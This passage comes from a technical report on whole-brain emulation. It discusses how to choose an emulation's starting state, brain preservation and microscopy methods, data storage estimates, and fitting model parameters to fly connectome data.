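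This evidence makes it fairly safe to leave momentary activity out of the scan. It doesn't show that wiring and synapse sizes are enough, because a patient cooled for circulatory arrest wakes with much the same receptors, ion channels and chemical marks on DNA as before. A memory that depended on any of these would survive the operation, but a scan of the brain's structure alone would miss it.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding that temporarily blocking protein production six or more days after training had no effect on recall. A long-term memory can therefore survive a pause in protein production, though existing proteins could still be storing it.

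Chemical fixation, unlike cooling, eliminates the differences in ion concentration across membranes. An emulation can start from standard concentrations, because the pumps that maintain them work in much the same way in everyone.

### Passing conditions and lasting traits

Slow conditions need more care, because each has a passing part and a part that may be typical of the person.

| Condition | Passing part | Lasting part | How to measure the lasting part |
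|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and body clock | Hours since waking; time of day | Sleep need; early or late riser | A movement sensor worn for a few weeks |
| Hormones | Daily and monthly swings | Usual levels of thyroid, sex and stress hormones | Repeated blood samples; hair |
| Temperature and blood supply | Fever, exercise | Narrowed arteries, high blood pressure | Medical records and one scan of blood flow |
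| Medication | Time since the last dose | Regular drugs and doses | Prescriptions and blood tests |
| Chronic illness and pain | A good or bad day | Usual symptoms and their source | Medical records and a diary |

Sleep shows why the passing part can usually come from general biology. In a widely used model, sleep pressure *S*, the need for sleep, rises towards 1 during waking and falls towards 0 during sleep:

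*awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18)*

*asleep: S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/4)*

Here *t* is in hours and *S₀* is the pressure at the start of the period. If an emulation wakes with the wrong value, the error shrinks to 41 per cent of its original size after 16 hours awake, and to 6 per cent after the next eight hours of sleep. An error in the rate at which pressure builds up would persist, making the emulation too sleepy or too alert every day.

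Hormones also need to be measured more than once. Cortisol, a stress hormone, is several times higher in the early morning than around midnight, so a single blood sample may reflect the time of day more than the person. Hair grows about a centimetre a month and takes up cortisol as it grows, so one centimetre gives roughly a month's average.

These measurements produce very little data. Hourly readings of 100 blood chemicals for a day, at two bytes each, would take less than five kilobytes. But a wrong value could push billions of cells in the same direction. A lasting thyroid deficiency, for example, can make someone sluggish and low in mood.

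The values also have to match the rest of the scan. Suppose a man has taken a benzodiazepine, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, every night for ten years. His brain has adapted to the drug, and the scan will record those adaptations. If the modellers leave out the drug, the emulation could wake up in withdrawal, with anxiety, insomnia or even seizures. They could include the drug and then reduce the dose gradually, as a doctor would.

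Temporary conditions can affect synapses too. Luisa de Vivo and colleagues (2017) found that the contact areas of synapses in mouse cortex were about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after a period awake. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance in a mouse model* reports that hippocampal synapses strengthened more readily as mice came out of torpor, a state like brief hibernation, but the effect was gone a day later. The scanning team should therefore record how long the person had been awake, and either start the emulation in a matching state or correct the synapses for the difference.

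A scan made soon after a final illness injures the brain might record a temporary injury as a lasting trait. In *Endogenous Recovery of Hippocampal Function Following Global Cerebral Ischemia*, young female mice had weaker synaptic strengthening a week after cardiac arrest but normal strengthening after 30 days.

Chronic pain can come partly from lasting changes in the nervous system and partly from a problem elsewhere in the body, such as a damaged joint. The brain scan might capture the changes in the brain, but an emulation that didn't simulate the joint could be in less pain than the original person. Most people would probably welcome that, but if years of pain had made someone irritable, relief might change her temperament by more than it normally varies in a month. She should decide before the scan whether she wants the pain reproduced.

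### Starting from sleep

People lose and regain waking activity every day, so sleep is a natural starting state. Modellers could proceed as follows:

1. Give every cell standard ion concentrations and a resting voltage, and set hormones and temperature to the person's usual night-time values.
2. Set neuromodulators to their levels in deep sleep and add weak random input until the neurons begin to fire.
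3. Let the activity settle until firing rates and brain waves resemble those of human sleep.
4. Connect the simulated body, raise the neuromodulators to waking levels, and only then switch on learning and homeostasis.

Leaving learning off at first matters because abnormal activity during the first steps could overwrite synapses that the scan had read correctly.

Surgical patients provide some evidence about how a silent brain restarts. The second part of *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Stecker et al., 2001) reports that during rewarming, responses to nerve stimulation returned first, followed by bursts of activity and then continuous waves. This order was not the reverse of the sequence seen during cooling. An emulation need not follow the same order, since it doesn't have to recover from cold, but its modellers should expect partial activity before normal waking.

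Starting an emulation from generic brain activity works only if the brain reaches the same condition from many starting points. Some circuits may have two stable states. Suppose the cells in a group excite one another, so that the group settles at 20 spikes a second if it starts above 10 and falls silent if it starts below. Starting it at 8 instead of 12 would then silence it. This error would matter little if the group was only holding a phone number in memory, but if it helped maintain a lasting mood, the emulation could wake up in the wrong mood.

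Electroconvulsive therapy gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Improvement in Depressive Symptoms Is Not Associated with the Severity of Autobiographical Amnesia* cites remission rates of 60 to 70 per cent, so mood can change after a disturbance of the whole brain. But patients usually need many sessions over several weeks, which suggests gradual changes in cells and synapses rather than a switch between two patterns of activity.

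A badly wrong starting state could cause a seizure, a lack of brain activity or failure to wake. Milder errors might look like jet lag or confusion. To investigate a fault, modellers could run copies started from different sleep stages with different random input, then compare them after a simulated week. If the fault fades in every copy, the starting state probably caused it. If it persists in only some copies, the brain may have more than one stable state, and the modellers would need evidence of which one was usual for this person. If it persists in every copy, a value elsewhere in the model is probably wrong.

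### A body for the emulation

The emulation needs a simulated body before it can be woken because the brain depends on constant feedback from the body. For example, when the brain signals for more cortisol, the adrenal glands release it, and the rising level suppresses the brain's signal. If modellers held cortisol at a fixed level, the signal would have no effect, and the emulation couldn't respond normally to stress. The emulation also needs signals such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and touch.

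Most of this body can be generic. People whose pituitary gland has failed take replacement hormones on a simple schedule and remain recognizably themselves, although many feel tired. Modellers could therefore use standard organs and adjust them to the person's usual hormone levels. Her limb lengths and vocal tract shape are more personal, since her skills depend on them, but ordinary body scans can measure both.

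The emulation's senses should also match the person's at first, including their faults. If she has been deaf in one ear for thirty years, her brain has adapted to hearing with the other. Giving the emulation two perfect ears on its first day would send its auditory circuits a lot of unfamiliar input, so modellers should reproduce the deafness first and offer to correct it later.

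## Choosing a scan and counting the data

Doctors can measure most of what the simulated body needs while the person is alive. The wiring, the synapses and most of the molecules have to be measured after death, because any method that can show every synapse requires cutting up the brain. A planner therefore needs a way to preserve the brain, a way to image it, and a list of measurements to make before death.

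### Preserving the brain

Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation in 2015, after testing it on rabbits and pigs. They pumped glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels to fix the tissue by linking neighbouring proteins. They then gradually replaced much of the water with antifreeze and cooled the brain to −135 °C, where it solidified as a glass without forming ice. Chemical change almost stops at that temperature, so the brain can be stored for decades until a suitable scanner is available.

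The procedure preserves the shapes of cells, their synapses and vesicles, and the myelin around axons. Most proteins stay close to where they were, and so does much of the DNA and RNA, although the chemical links make both harder to read. Voltages and ion gradients are lost, along with many small molecules that wash out. The procedure also stops proteins from working, so a scan could count the ion channels in a fixed membrane, but nobody could test how they open.

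The fixative has to reach every part of the brain through open blood vessels. Clots and swelling can block these vessels within minutes of the heart stopping, so someone who dies slowly in hospital may have far less of their brain preserved than a healthy pig did. A blocked vessel would leave a whole patch of tissue unpreserved, rather than scattered synapses.

### What to record while the person is alive

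*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes recording and stimulating the neurons of a living roundworm, then mapping the molecules and wiring of the same worm. Existing worm data come from different animals, which makes them hard to combine. The same reasoning applies to people, but recordings of a living human brain cover very little of it.

Functional MRI can cover the whole brain in cubes a millimetre across, but each cube holds tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood-flow signal it measures takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. Electrodes can detect single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe probes that surgeons have used to record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant stays in place for years and has 1,024 electrodes. If each electrode recorded one neuron, the implant would cover one in every 84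 million neurons in the brain.

These recordings can't supply values for individual neurons across the brain, but they can show the usual firing rates in a few places and the person's typical large-scale activity. The rest of the list is easier to collect:

- **Behaviour:** speech, movement, reaction times, choices and long interviews about the person's life, repeated over several months and before any final illness.
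- **Blood chemistry:** the repeated samples described in the previous section.
- **Genome:** a sequence from fresh blood, since fixation damages DNA.
- **Living tissue:** a small piece of cortex, if the person needs brain surgery anyway, in which physiologists could measure how synapse size relates to strength.

The most intensively studied volunteers have spent about 200 hours in an MRI scanner. At 60 gigabytes an hour, that comes to 12 terabytes, and video and electrode recordings might double it.

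### Electron microscopy

Almost every existing map of a brain's synapses comes from electron microscopy. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in osmium, a heavy metal that makes cell membranes stand out. They then either cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and repeat. Shaving can give finer depth resolution but destroys each layer, whereas a team can keep cut sections and image some of them again.

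Tracing the thinnest axons requires voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. The fastest machines use 91 electron beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for interruptions. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres, so one machine would need about 190,000 years at the higher speed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 machines to finish the scan within a decade.

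Electron microscopy shows structure well but chemistry poorly. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that receptors, ion channels and the effects of neuromodulators are largely invisible in such images. Electrical synapses are also easy to miss, because the gap between the two cells is only about 2 nanometres wide.

### Expansion microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes can't separate objects closer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by making the tissue bigger. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used it to trace densely packed neurons in mice, with a method they call LICONN:

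1. They fixed the brain with formaldehyde and acrylamide, a gel ingredient, and cut it into slices, usually 50 micrometres thick.
2. They attached chemical anchors to the proteins and formed a gel throughout the slice.
3. They heated the gel in detergent to loosen the tissue, then soaked it in water until it swelled about fourfold.
4. Where they wanted to find particular proteins, they added antibodies that stick to them.
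5. They formed a second swelling gel, which brought the total expansion to about 16-fold in each direction, and stained all the protein.
6. They photographed the result with a standard light microscope.

The resolution, measured in the original tissue, was about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. To check their tracing, the team used mice in which some neurons also made a fluorescent protein. Tracers who could not see the fluorescence followed 37 stretches of axon, totalling 0.88 millimetres, and took a wrong turn in one. The sample is small, but at that rate a one-centimetre axon would contain about 11 errors. In a separate test, an annotator could connect 93 per cent of spine heads to a dendrite. The rest may not be a random selection, since spines with thin necks are the hardest to follow.

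The antibodies located proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, as well as a glutamate receptor, a calcium channel and a potassium channel. They also revealed electrical connections between astrocytes. Electrical synapses between neurons mostly use a different protein, so detecting them would require a different antibody. The heat and detergent destroy some proteins' binding sites, and a team would have to test every antibody on human tissue.

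Swelling also makes measurements less certain, because the amount of expansion varies. Across four samples, it averaged 15.4-fold with a standard deviation of 1.7, or 11 per cent. If a gel swelled 11 per cent more than the modellers assumed, they would overestimate the volume of every synapse in it by more than a third. A human brain would fill thousands of gels, and each would need its own correction. A regular protein lattice beneath the membrane of many axons might serve as a built-in ruler, since it repeated about every 89 nanometres in the images.

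LICONN imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. One microscope would take over 900,000 years to image a human brain at that speed, and the brain would swell into about five cubic metres of gel. But the microscope is far cheaper than a 91-beam machine, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect faster optics to remove much of the difference in speed.

| Layer | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy with labels |
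|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Direct, though electrical synapses are easy to miss | Direct; electrical synapses need a label |
| Synaptome | Size direct; strength and transmitter indirect; most proteins not visible | Size and labelled proteins direct; strength indirect |
| Cell state | Cell type indirect; ion channels not visible | Labelled channels direct; excitability indirect |
| Receptor maps | Not visible | Direct for labelled receptors |
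| Glial and homeostatic state | Cell shapes and myelin direct; set points not visible | The same, plus labelled proteins |
| Global physiology | Blood vessels only | Blood vessels only |

As described in earlier sections, the scan must record the partners and size of every synapse, but most molecules need to be measured only in samples. Expansion microscopy suits these requirements better than electron microscopy. The team could apply a few labels across the whole brain, such as those for inhibitory and electrical synapses, and a larger set in samples from each region. Existing methods can label about 20 proteins in the same tissue. If expansion loses too many human axons, the team could use electron microscopy for most of the brain and set aside small blocks for labelling. Scanning neighbouring blocks of one donated brain by both methods would show which makes fewer errors.

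The team must also choose the scan before the person dies, because the two preparations use different fixatives. LICONN uses formaldehyde and needs acrylamide in the fixative, while McIntyre and Fahy used glutaraldehyde, which links proteins more tightly and can block antibodies. An animal study should test whether a vitrified brain can still be expanded and labelled.

### Inferring chemistry from images

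Software can recover some of the chemistry that electron microscopy doesn't show. The classifier that identified six fly transmitters from images comes from Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*. They trained it on cubes of tissue 640 nanometres wide, each centred on a synapse whose transmitter they already knew. To find out which features it relied on, they used a second program to redraw synapses as if they released a different transmitter. For example, acetylcholine synapses had a brighter gap between the cells, and glutamate vesicles were slightly larger than GABA vesicles.

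The team classified each neuron by a majority vote among its synapses, but this still misclassified 6 per cent of neurons. If the errors at different synapses were independent, a vote among 30 of them would almost never be wrong. The misclassified neurons must therefore have many synapses that were misclassified in the same way. The classifier did slightly worse on a second fly brain, where it was right for 78 per cent of synapses and 91 per cent of neurons.

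The classifier was least reliable for serotonin, correctly identifying only 33 to 38 per cent of known serotonin cell types. It also labelled Kenyon cells, which the fly needs for smell memories, as releasing dopamine instead of acetylcholine. It made that mistake in both brains, so agreement between two scans doesn't show that a label is right. An emulation that used the wrong label would turn the fast signals from those cells into slow ones, even if its wiring were perfect.

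Wrong labels do the most harm when they mostly affect one kind of input. Suppose a neuron receives 90 units of excitation and 80 of inhibition, for a net input of 10. If the software mislabels 6 per cent of each kind as the other, the net input falls to 8.8. If it mislabels 6 per cent of the excitatory inputs only, the net input falls to −0.8 and the neuron stops firing.

Transmitters should be easier to identify in human brains. Experts can usually distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses in mammals by their shape. Most neurons that release serotonin, dopamine or noradrenaline have their cell bodies in a few known places, so tracing an axon back to its cell body would often identify its transmitter. But knowing the transmitter doesn't tell us which receptors the receiving cell has, and there are no robust methods for detecting peptide signals, according to *Connectome-driven neural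 inventory of a complete visual system*.

Tavakoli and colleagues trained similar software to predict from the general protein stain alone where two synaptic proteins lie. It scored 0.92 for detecting complete excitatory synapses, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A team could therefore label part of a brain and infer the same proteins elsewhere. This works only for features that affect a synapse's appearance, so two synapses that look alike but differ in their receptors would get the same prediction.

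### A data budget for one brain

The budget below assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and allows the following for each synapse:

- **Partner:** 37 bits to name one of 86 billion receiving neurons. The list files each synapse under its sending neuron, which therefore needs no extra bits.
- **Position:** 50 bits to place it in one of the brain's 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres.
- **Size:** 5 bits, enough for the 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues distinguished.
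- **Type:** 6 bits, enough for the 37 subtypes in the mouse synapse atlas.

Each neuron gets 10,000 bits for the thickness of its branches and their myelin, 13 bits for its cell type, and 1,000 bits for 100 values specific to that neuron, such as channel densities and a set point. The most detailed list adds the amounts of 100 proteins at every synapse and of 1,000 proteins in each of 100 parts of every neuron, with 5 bits for each amount.

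| Data, in petabytes | Wiring only | With synapse and cell labels | Extensive molecular detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse partners | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Synapse positions | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Neuron shapes | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Synapse sizes and types | – | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Cell types and each neuron's own values | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Proteins at synapses | – | – | 10.6 |
| Proteins in the rest of the neuron | – | – | 5.4 |
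| **Total** | **2.0** | **2.2** | **18.2** |

Adding labels to the wiring increases the total by only about 12 per cent, so storage is no reason to leave them out. Glia are roughly as numerous as neurons and would add about 0.1 petabytes if allotted the same storage per cell.

Most of the data in the first two lists are addresses (each synapse's partner and position), which better coding could shrink considerably. Limiting each neuron to 10,000 possible partners, as in the earlier comparison with the genome, would reduce the partner entry to 13 bits. Recording each position relative to the previous synapse on the same axon might take 15 bits. The labelled list would then need about 1 petabyte.

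The number of synapses affects the amount of data more than the number of values recorded for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain. The best estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17 per cent, covers only the neocortex. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the labelled list would grow to 12 petabytes, while recording ten times as many values for each neuron would add only 0.1 petabytes.

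In the third list, the size of the largest item depends on how many proteins the planner measures at each synapse, and each extra hundred proteins adds 10.6 petabytes. Recording single molecules would take far more storage. If a synapse has 10,000 protein molecules of interest, and each takes 10 bits to identify and 20 to locate, the total would be 6.4 exabytes, nearly 3,000 times the labelled list. A planner should therefore want evidence that the arrangement of single molecules differs between people in a way that matters before agreeing to record it.

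### Raw images

The images are far larger than any of these lists. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, one brain produces about 2.4 zettabytes, roughly a million times as much as the labelled list. That is about 15 per cent of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 16 zettabytes. Most of the image data shows the insides of cells and, repeatedly, the same membranes. Voxels 20 nanometres wide would cut the total to an eighth, but thin axons would be harder to follow. Each separately imaged label adds another full set of images.

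Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without harming neuron tracing, which would bring one brain down to about 19 exabytes. But a method that preserves the outlines of cells might still blur the faint differences used to identify transmitters. Before compressing everything, the team should check that the software still identifies transmitters and synapse sizes correctly, and it should keep the images after extracting the list in case the list proves incomplete.

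### How much has been mapped

The table shows how far synapse-level mapping had progressed by September 2026, when Kyllmann and Keesey published their review.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete nervous systems of about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete brains of both sexes, and the nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, and a first comprehensive map |
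| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain |

The images of the human sample alone take up 1.4 petabytes, most of the space that the wiring list for an entire brain would need. Correcting the software's tracing took more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. A newer system called PATHFINDER made correction 84 times as fast on high-quality images, but a whole brain would still take nearly two million years, so software will have to do almost all of this work unaided.

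The largest project on the human brain, SYNAPSE, works at a coarser scale. This collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. At its published speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, that would take a little over two years. The images won't show synapses, but they should show where cells lie and where long fibre tracts run. X-ray imaging does little damage to tissue, so a similar scan could perhaps be done before the finer one and help to rejoin axons broken by cutting.

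Current mouse projects aim to scan 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. Imaging a whole mouse brain would take twenty of the 91-beam machines about four years. A team planning a human scan should wait until a whole mouse brain has been imaged, and preferably several, because a bad choice of fixative or a missing label can be corrected in the next mouse. A person's brain can stay in storage in the meantime.

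## Filling in and fitting the values that were not read

Even a labelled scan of a whole mouse brain would lack many of the numbers a running model needs. No image shows the voltage at which a cell fires, how quickly it responds, or exactly how much a synapse of a given size changes its voltage. Modellers can fill in these values from general biology or fit them, adjusting them until the model matches something they know. Researchers have tried both on real wiring, mostly in the fruit fly.

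### One set of values for every neuron

The simplest approach is to treat all neurons as identical. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire brain that researchers had proofread by then. In their model, a neuron's voltage *v* follows two equations:

*dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g / τ*

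Here *V* is the resting voltage, −52 mV, and *g* is the input from other neurons. The input fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. At −45 mV the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike changes *g* in each receiving neuron by

*w = ± W × number of synapses*

with a plus sign if the sending neuron is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. The team took these signs from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from images.

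Every constant came from earlier work except *W*, the strength of one synapse. Shiu and colleagues set *W* to 0.275 mV because, at that value, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. According to the equations, a single synapse at this value shifts the voltage by at most 0.04 mV, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to be active together to make a resting neuron fire.

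The team tested the model by using light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watching for the proboscis to lift. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would suppress feeding, which further experiments confirmed. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, it correctly predicted that one group of sensory neurons would not strongly excite a key cell, despite making 78 synapses onto it.

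The model was right on 91 per cent of 164 testable predictions. This makes it look better than it is, because 106 of those predictions were about whether a type of neuron moves the proboscis, and most types don't. Predicting that none of them would do so would have been right in 87 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 95 per cent. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84 per cent of the time.

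The exact value of *W* hardly mattered. Changing it by 30 per cent in either direction, while adjusting the sensory input to compensate, left the model 85 to 88 per cent accurate. It mattered more whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

Some of the errors come from leaving out background firing. No neuron in the model fires without input, so silencing an inhibitory cell can't release the cells it normally inhibits. This may be why the model missed one type of neuron that triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also missed a type that seems to act through peptides. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Kyllmann and Keesey think such models can predict the behavior of populations of neurons but not of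 single cells.

These experiments used different flies from the one whose brain supplied the wiring. The results therefore show that one fly's wiring, with generic values filled in, can reproduce what flies in general do, but not whether the model has that fly's own habits.

### Values shared by cell type and trained on a task

Real neurons differ by type. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let their model's values differ in the same way and used a task to find them. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Most of these cells signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, so a neuron's voltage *Vᵢ* follows an equation of this form:

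*Tᵢ × dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Eᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ × max(0, Vⱼ) + light*

*wᵢⱼ = ± a × Nᵢⱼ*

*Nᵢⱼ*, the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, came from the wiring. All neurons of the same type share a time constant *T* and a resting voltage *E*. All connections from one given type to another share *a*, the strength of a single synapse. That leaves 734 unknown values, about 130 for the cells and 600 for the synapses. Without the wiring, the team would have had to estimate more than a million.

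The team then trained the model to detect motion in film clips. A separate decoding network estimated the motion from the model neurons' activity at each instant. Motion can't be detected from a single instant, so the model neurons themselves had to compare the input over time. Training adjusted all the unknown values step by step to reduce the error in the estimates. The team trained 50 models this way and concentrated on the ten best.

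The models were not trained on recordings from real neurons, so the team could check the results against 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some visual neurons respond more to light and others to dark. Together, the ten best models gave the right preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established one. They also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports a less favourable comparison by Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford. In their recordings from the same part of the fly's brain, cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond similarly. Clandinin thinks models built from wiring give a "sketch" of what a region does but are unreliable about individual cell types.

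Lappalainen and colleagues also took information away from the model to see which parts it needed:

- **Trained values:** with complete wiring but random values, the models still predicted light and dark preferences well, but predicted responses to motion poorly.
- **Connections between individual cells:** models that had only the connections between cell types predicted neural activity poorly, even after training.
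- **Synapse counts:** without the counts, the models could identify which cells detect motion, but not which direction each cell prefers.
- **Cell types:** merging the four subtypes of T4, and those of T5, did no harm. Merging all types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed cells made the predictions as bad as random values did.

The second result bears on filling in wiring because training could not make up for missing cell-to-cell wiring when only the rules about which cell types connect were known. This was true even though the fly's visual system is one of the most regular circuits known and the task was well defined. The results on synapse counts are also a reason to keep the synapse sizes from a human scan.

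Even with complete wiring, training a model on a task can give its cells the wrong responses. The 50 models fell into three groups according to how one subtype, T4c, responded. In living flies, T4c prefers upward motion. The group with this preference had an average task error of 5.297, while the group that preferred downward motion had an error of 5.316, less than half a per cent higher, so task performance alone barely distinguished them. Recording the direction T4c prefers in a fly would be enough to rule out the wrong group, and the remaining models also had the right responses in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

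### Fitting to recordings

A recording helps because wiring alone leaves a circuit's behaviour open. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a synapse of strength 1, and its activity *x* follows

*T × dx/dt = −x + g × x*

where *g* is its gain, or how strongly it responds to input. With *T* at 20 milliseconds and a gain of 0.9, its activity fades with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. With a gain of 0.99 it takes ten times as long, and with a gain of 1.1 the activity grows instead. No wiring diagram could distinguish these cases, but a few seconds of recording would.

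Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in entire networks. They used pairs of simulated networks called teacher and student. The teacher stands for a real brain, and the student has the same wiring but doesn't have the teacher's gains and other cell settings. One simple version of such a network is

*T × dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ × rⱼ*, with *rⱼ = φ(gⱼ × xⱼ + bⱼ)*

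Here *J* is the shared wiring, *r* is a neuron's output, *φ* is a curve that converts input into firing, and *g* and *b* are the unknown gain and bias of each cell. The teacher and student can behave quite differently at first. The researchers then adjusted the student's settings until some of its neurons matched recordings of the same neurons in the teacher, and compared the remaining neurons across the two networks.

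The unrecorded neurons also came to resemble the teacher's, well above chance. In a talk on the same work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran said that wiring alone is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task, but that adding recordings from a small subset of neurons can be. The method failed when the student lacked the teacher's wiring.

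Recording a subset of neurons can be enough because, when the wiring is known, each neuron's recording also provides information about its partners. Suppose an unrecorded cell sends signals to a recorded cell through a synapse of strength 2, and the recorded cell receives 6 units of input. The unrecorded cell's output must then be 3. If the synapse's strength were unknown, an output of 1 through a synapse of strength 6 would fit the recording equally well.

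A neuron has thousands of inputs, and a single recording can't separate them all. But the activity of neurons in a circuit usually rises and falls together in a limited number of patterns. In the fly's compass, a ring of cells that tracks the fly's heading, the activity of dozens of neurons depends mostly on that one number. Once recordings have revealed the patterns, we can work out from the wiring what input the other cells receive.

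Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the number of neurons researchers must record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on how many neurons the network has, so it varies from circuit to circuit. They tested this on wiring from the adult fly's compass circuit and from the circuit that controls crawling in fly larvae. Their theory also ranks neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions, so experimenters could record the most useful ones first.

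This is encouraging for emulating large brains, but the test was easier than the real problem because the student used the same equations as the teacher, whereas a model of a brain is always simpler than the brain. A model can also match activity while some of its settings are wrong. As with the worm model fitted to its recordings, an error may show only when something such as a drug disturbs the circuit.

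Models fitted to recordings can also make accurate predictions without any wiring data. Zanichelli and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to films it had not been trained on. They used one central network for eight mice and retrained only the input and output parts for each animal, which worked better than training a separate network for each mouse. But the central network doesn't correspond to any mouse's circuits, so the result is a simulation and not an emulation. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that adding biological constraints to a fitted network improved its predictions in new conditions, such as when experimenters control neurons with light.

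| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues | Beiran and Litwin-Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values they adjusted | One for the whole brain | 734, shared by cell type | Settings of every neuron |
| What they adjusted them to match | Firing of one motor neuron | Motion in film clips | Activity of some of the neurons |
| What they checked | 164 predictions about living flies | 26 studies of living flies | The remaining neurons of a simulated network |
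| Main weakness | No background firing or modulators | Different solutions perform almost equally well | Assumes that the equations are right |

### Values that fit only one map

Fitted values may not work in another brain, or even in a corrected map of the same one. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks with compass wiring from four flies to store a heading. After training, the error was less than 2 degrees. Changing every connection strength by 1 per cent raised it to between 10 and 28 degrees. The self-exciting neuron described above has the same weakness. To hold a memory, its gain must be almost exactly 1, and a small change makes its activity fade or grow.

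Transferring the trained settings to another fly's wiring gave errors of 82 to 92 degrees, close to the 90 expected from guessing. The team then trained networks with added noise, which made them less accurate but more robust. They also refitted about thirty gains, one per cell type, after each transfer.

| What changed | Typical error after the move | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for discarding weak connections, same fly | 45° | 8° |
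| Software for detecting synapses, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| The fly | 88° | 57° |

Using different synapse-detection software degraded the fitted model about as much as using a different fly. Improving the map of a scanned brain will therefore probably require fitting the model again.

The compass circuit in a living fly is probably less fragile than this. In recordings from flies, it drifted gradually in darkness rather than failing abruptly. Synapses also fluctuate by far more than 1 per cent, as the evidence on spines showed. If a fitted emulation stops working when its synapses change by 1 per cent, it probably lacks something that stabilizes the real circuit. Modellers can check for this by adding small random errors to the values before they trust the fit.

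### Whether good performance shows that the wiring matters

When a model with real wiring performs well, the wiring isn't necessarily the reason. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) kept the fly's connections, made the strength of each one trainable, and taught the network sums such as 38 + 45. Flies have no need for arithmetic, so success at a trained task is weak evidence of what the wiring is for.

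Researchers usually try to rule this out by shuffling the wiring and showing that performance drops. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled their connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all simulations of the real wiring. But they had chosen *W* to make sugar activate MN9 in the real wiring, and they used the same value for the shuffled networks. Sugar might have activated MN9 in some of those networks with a different *W*.

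*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compares three ways of handling the unmeasured values. *S* is a model's score on a task.

- **P1, transferred tuning:** tune the values until the real wiring works, then use them for the shuffled wiring too. The result is the average of *S(real) − S(shuffled)* over all the settings at which the real wiring works.
- **P2, separate tuning:** tune each wiring on its own. The result is the average of the five best *S(real)* minus the average of the five best *S(shuffled)*.
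- **P3, realistic tuning:** do the same as in P2, but only with settings that independent measurements of the animal allow.

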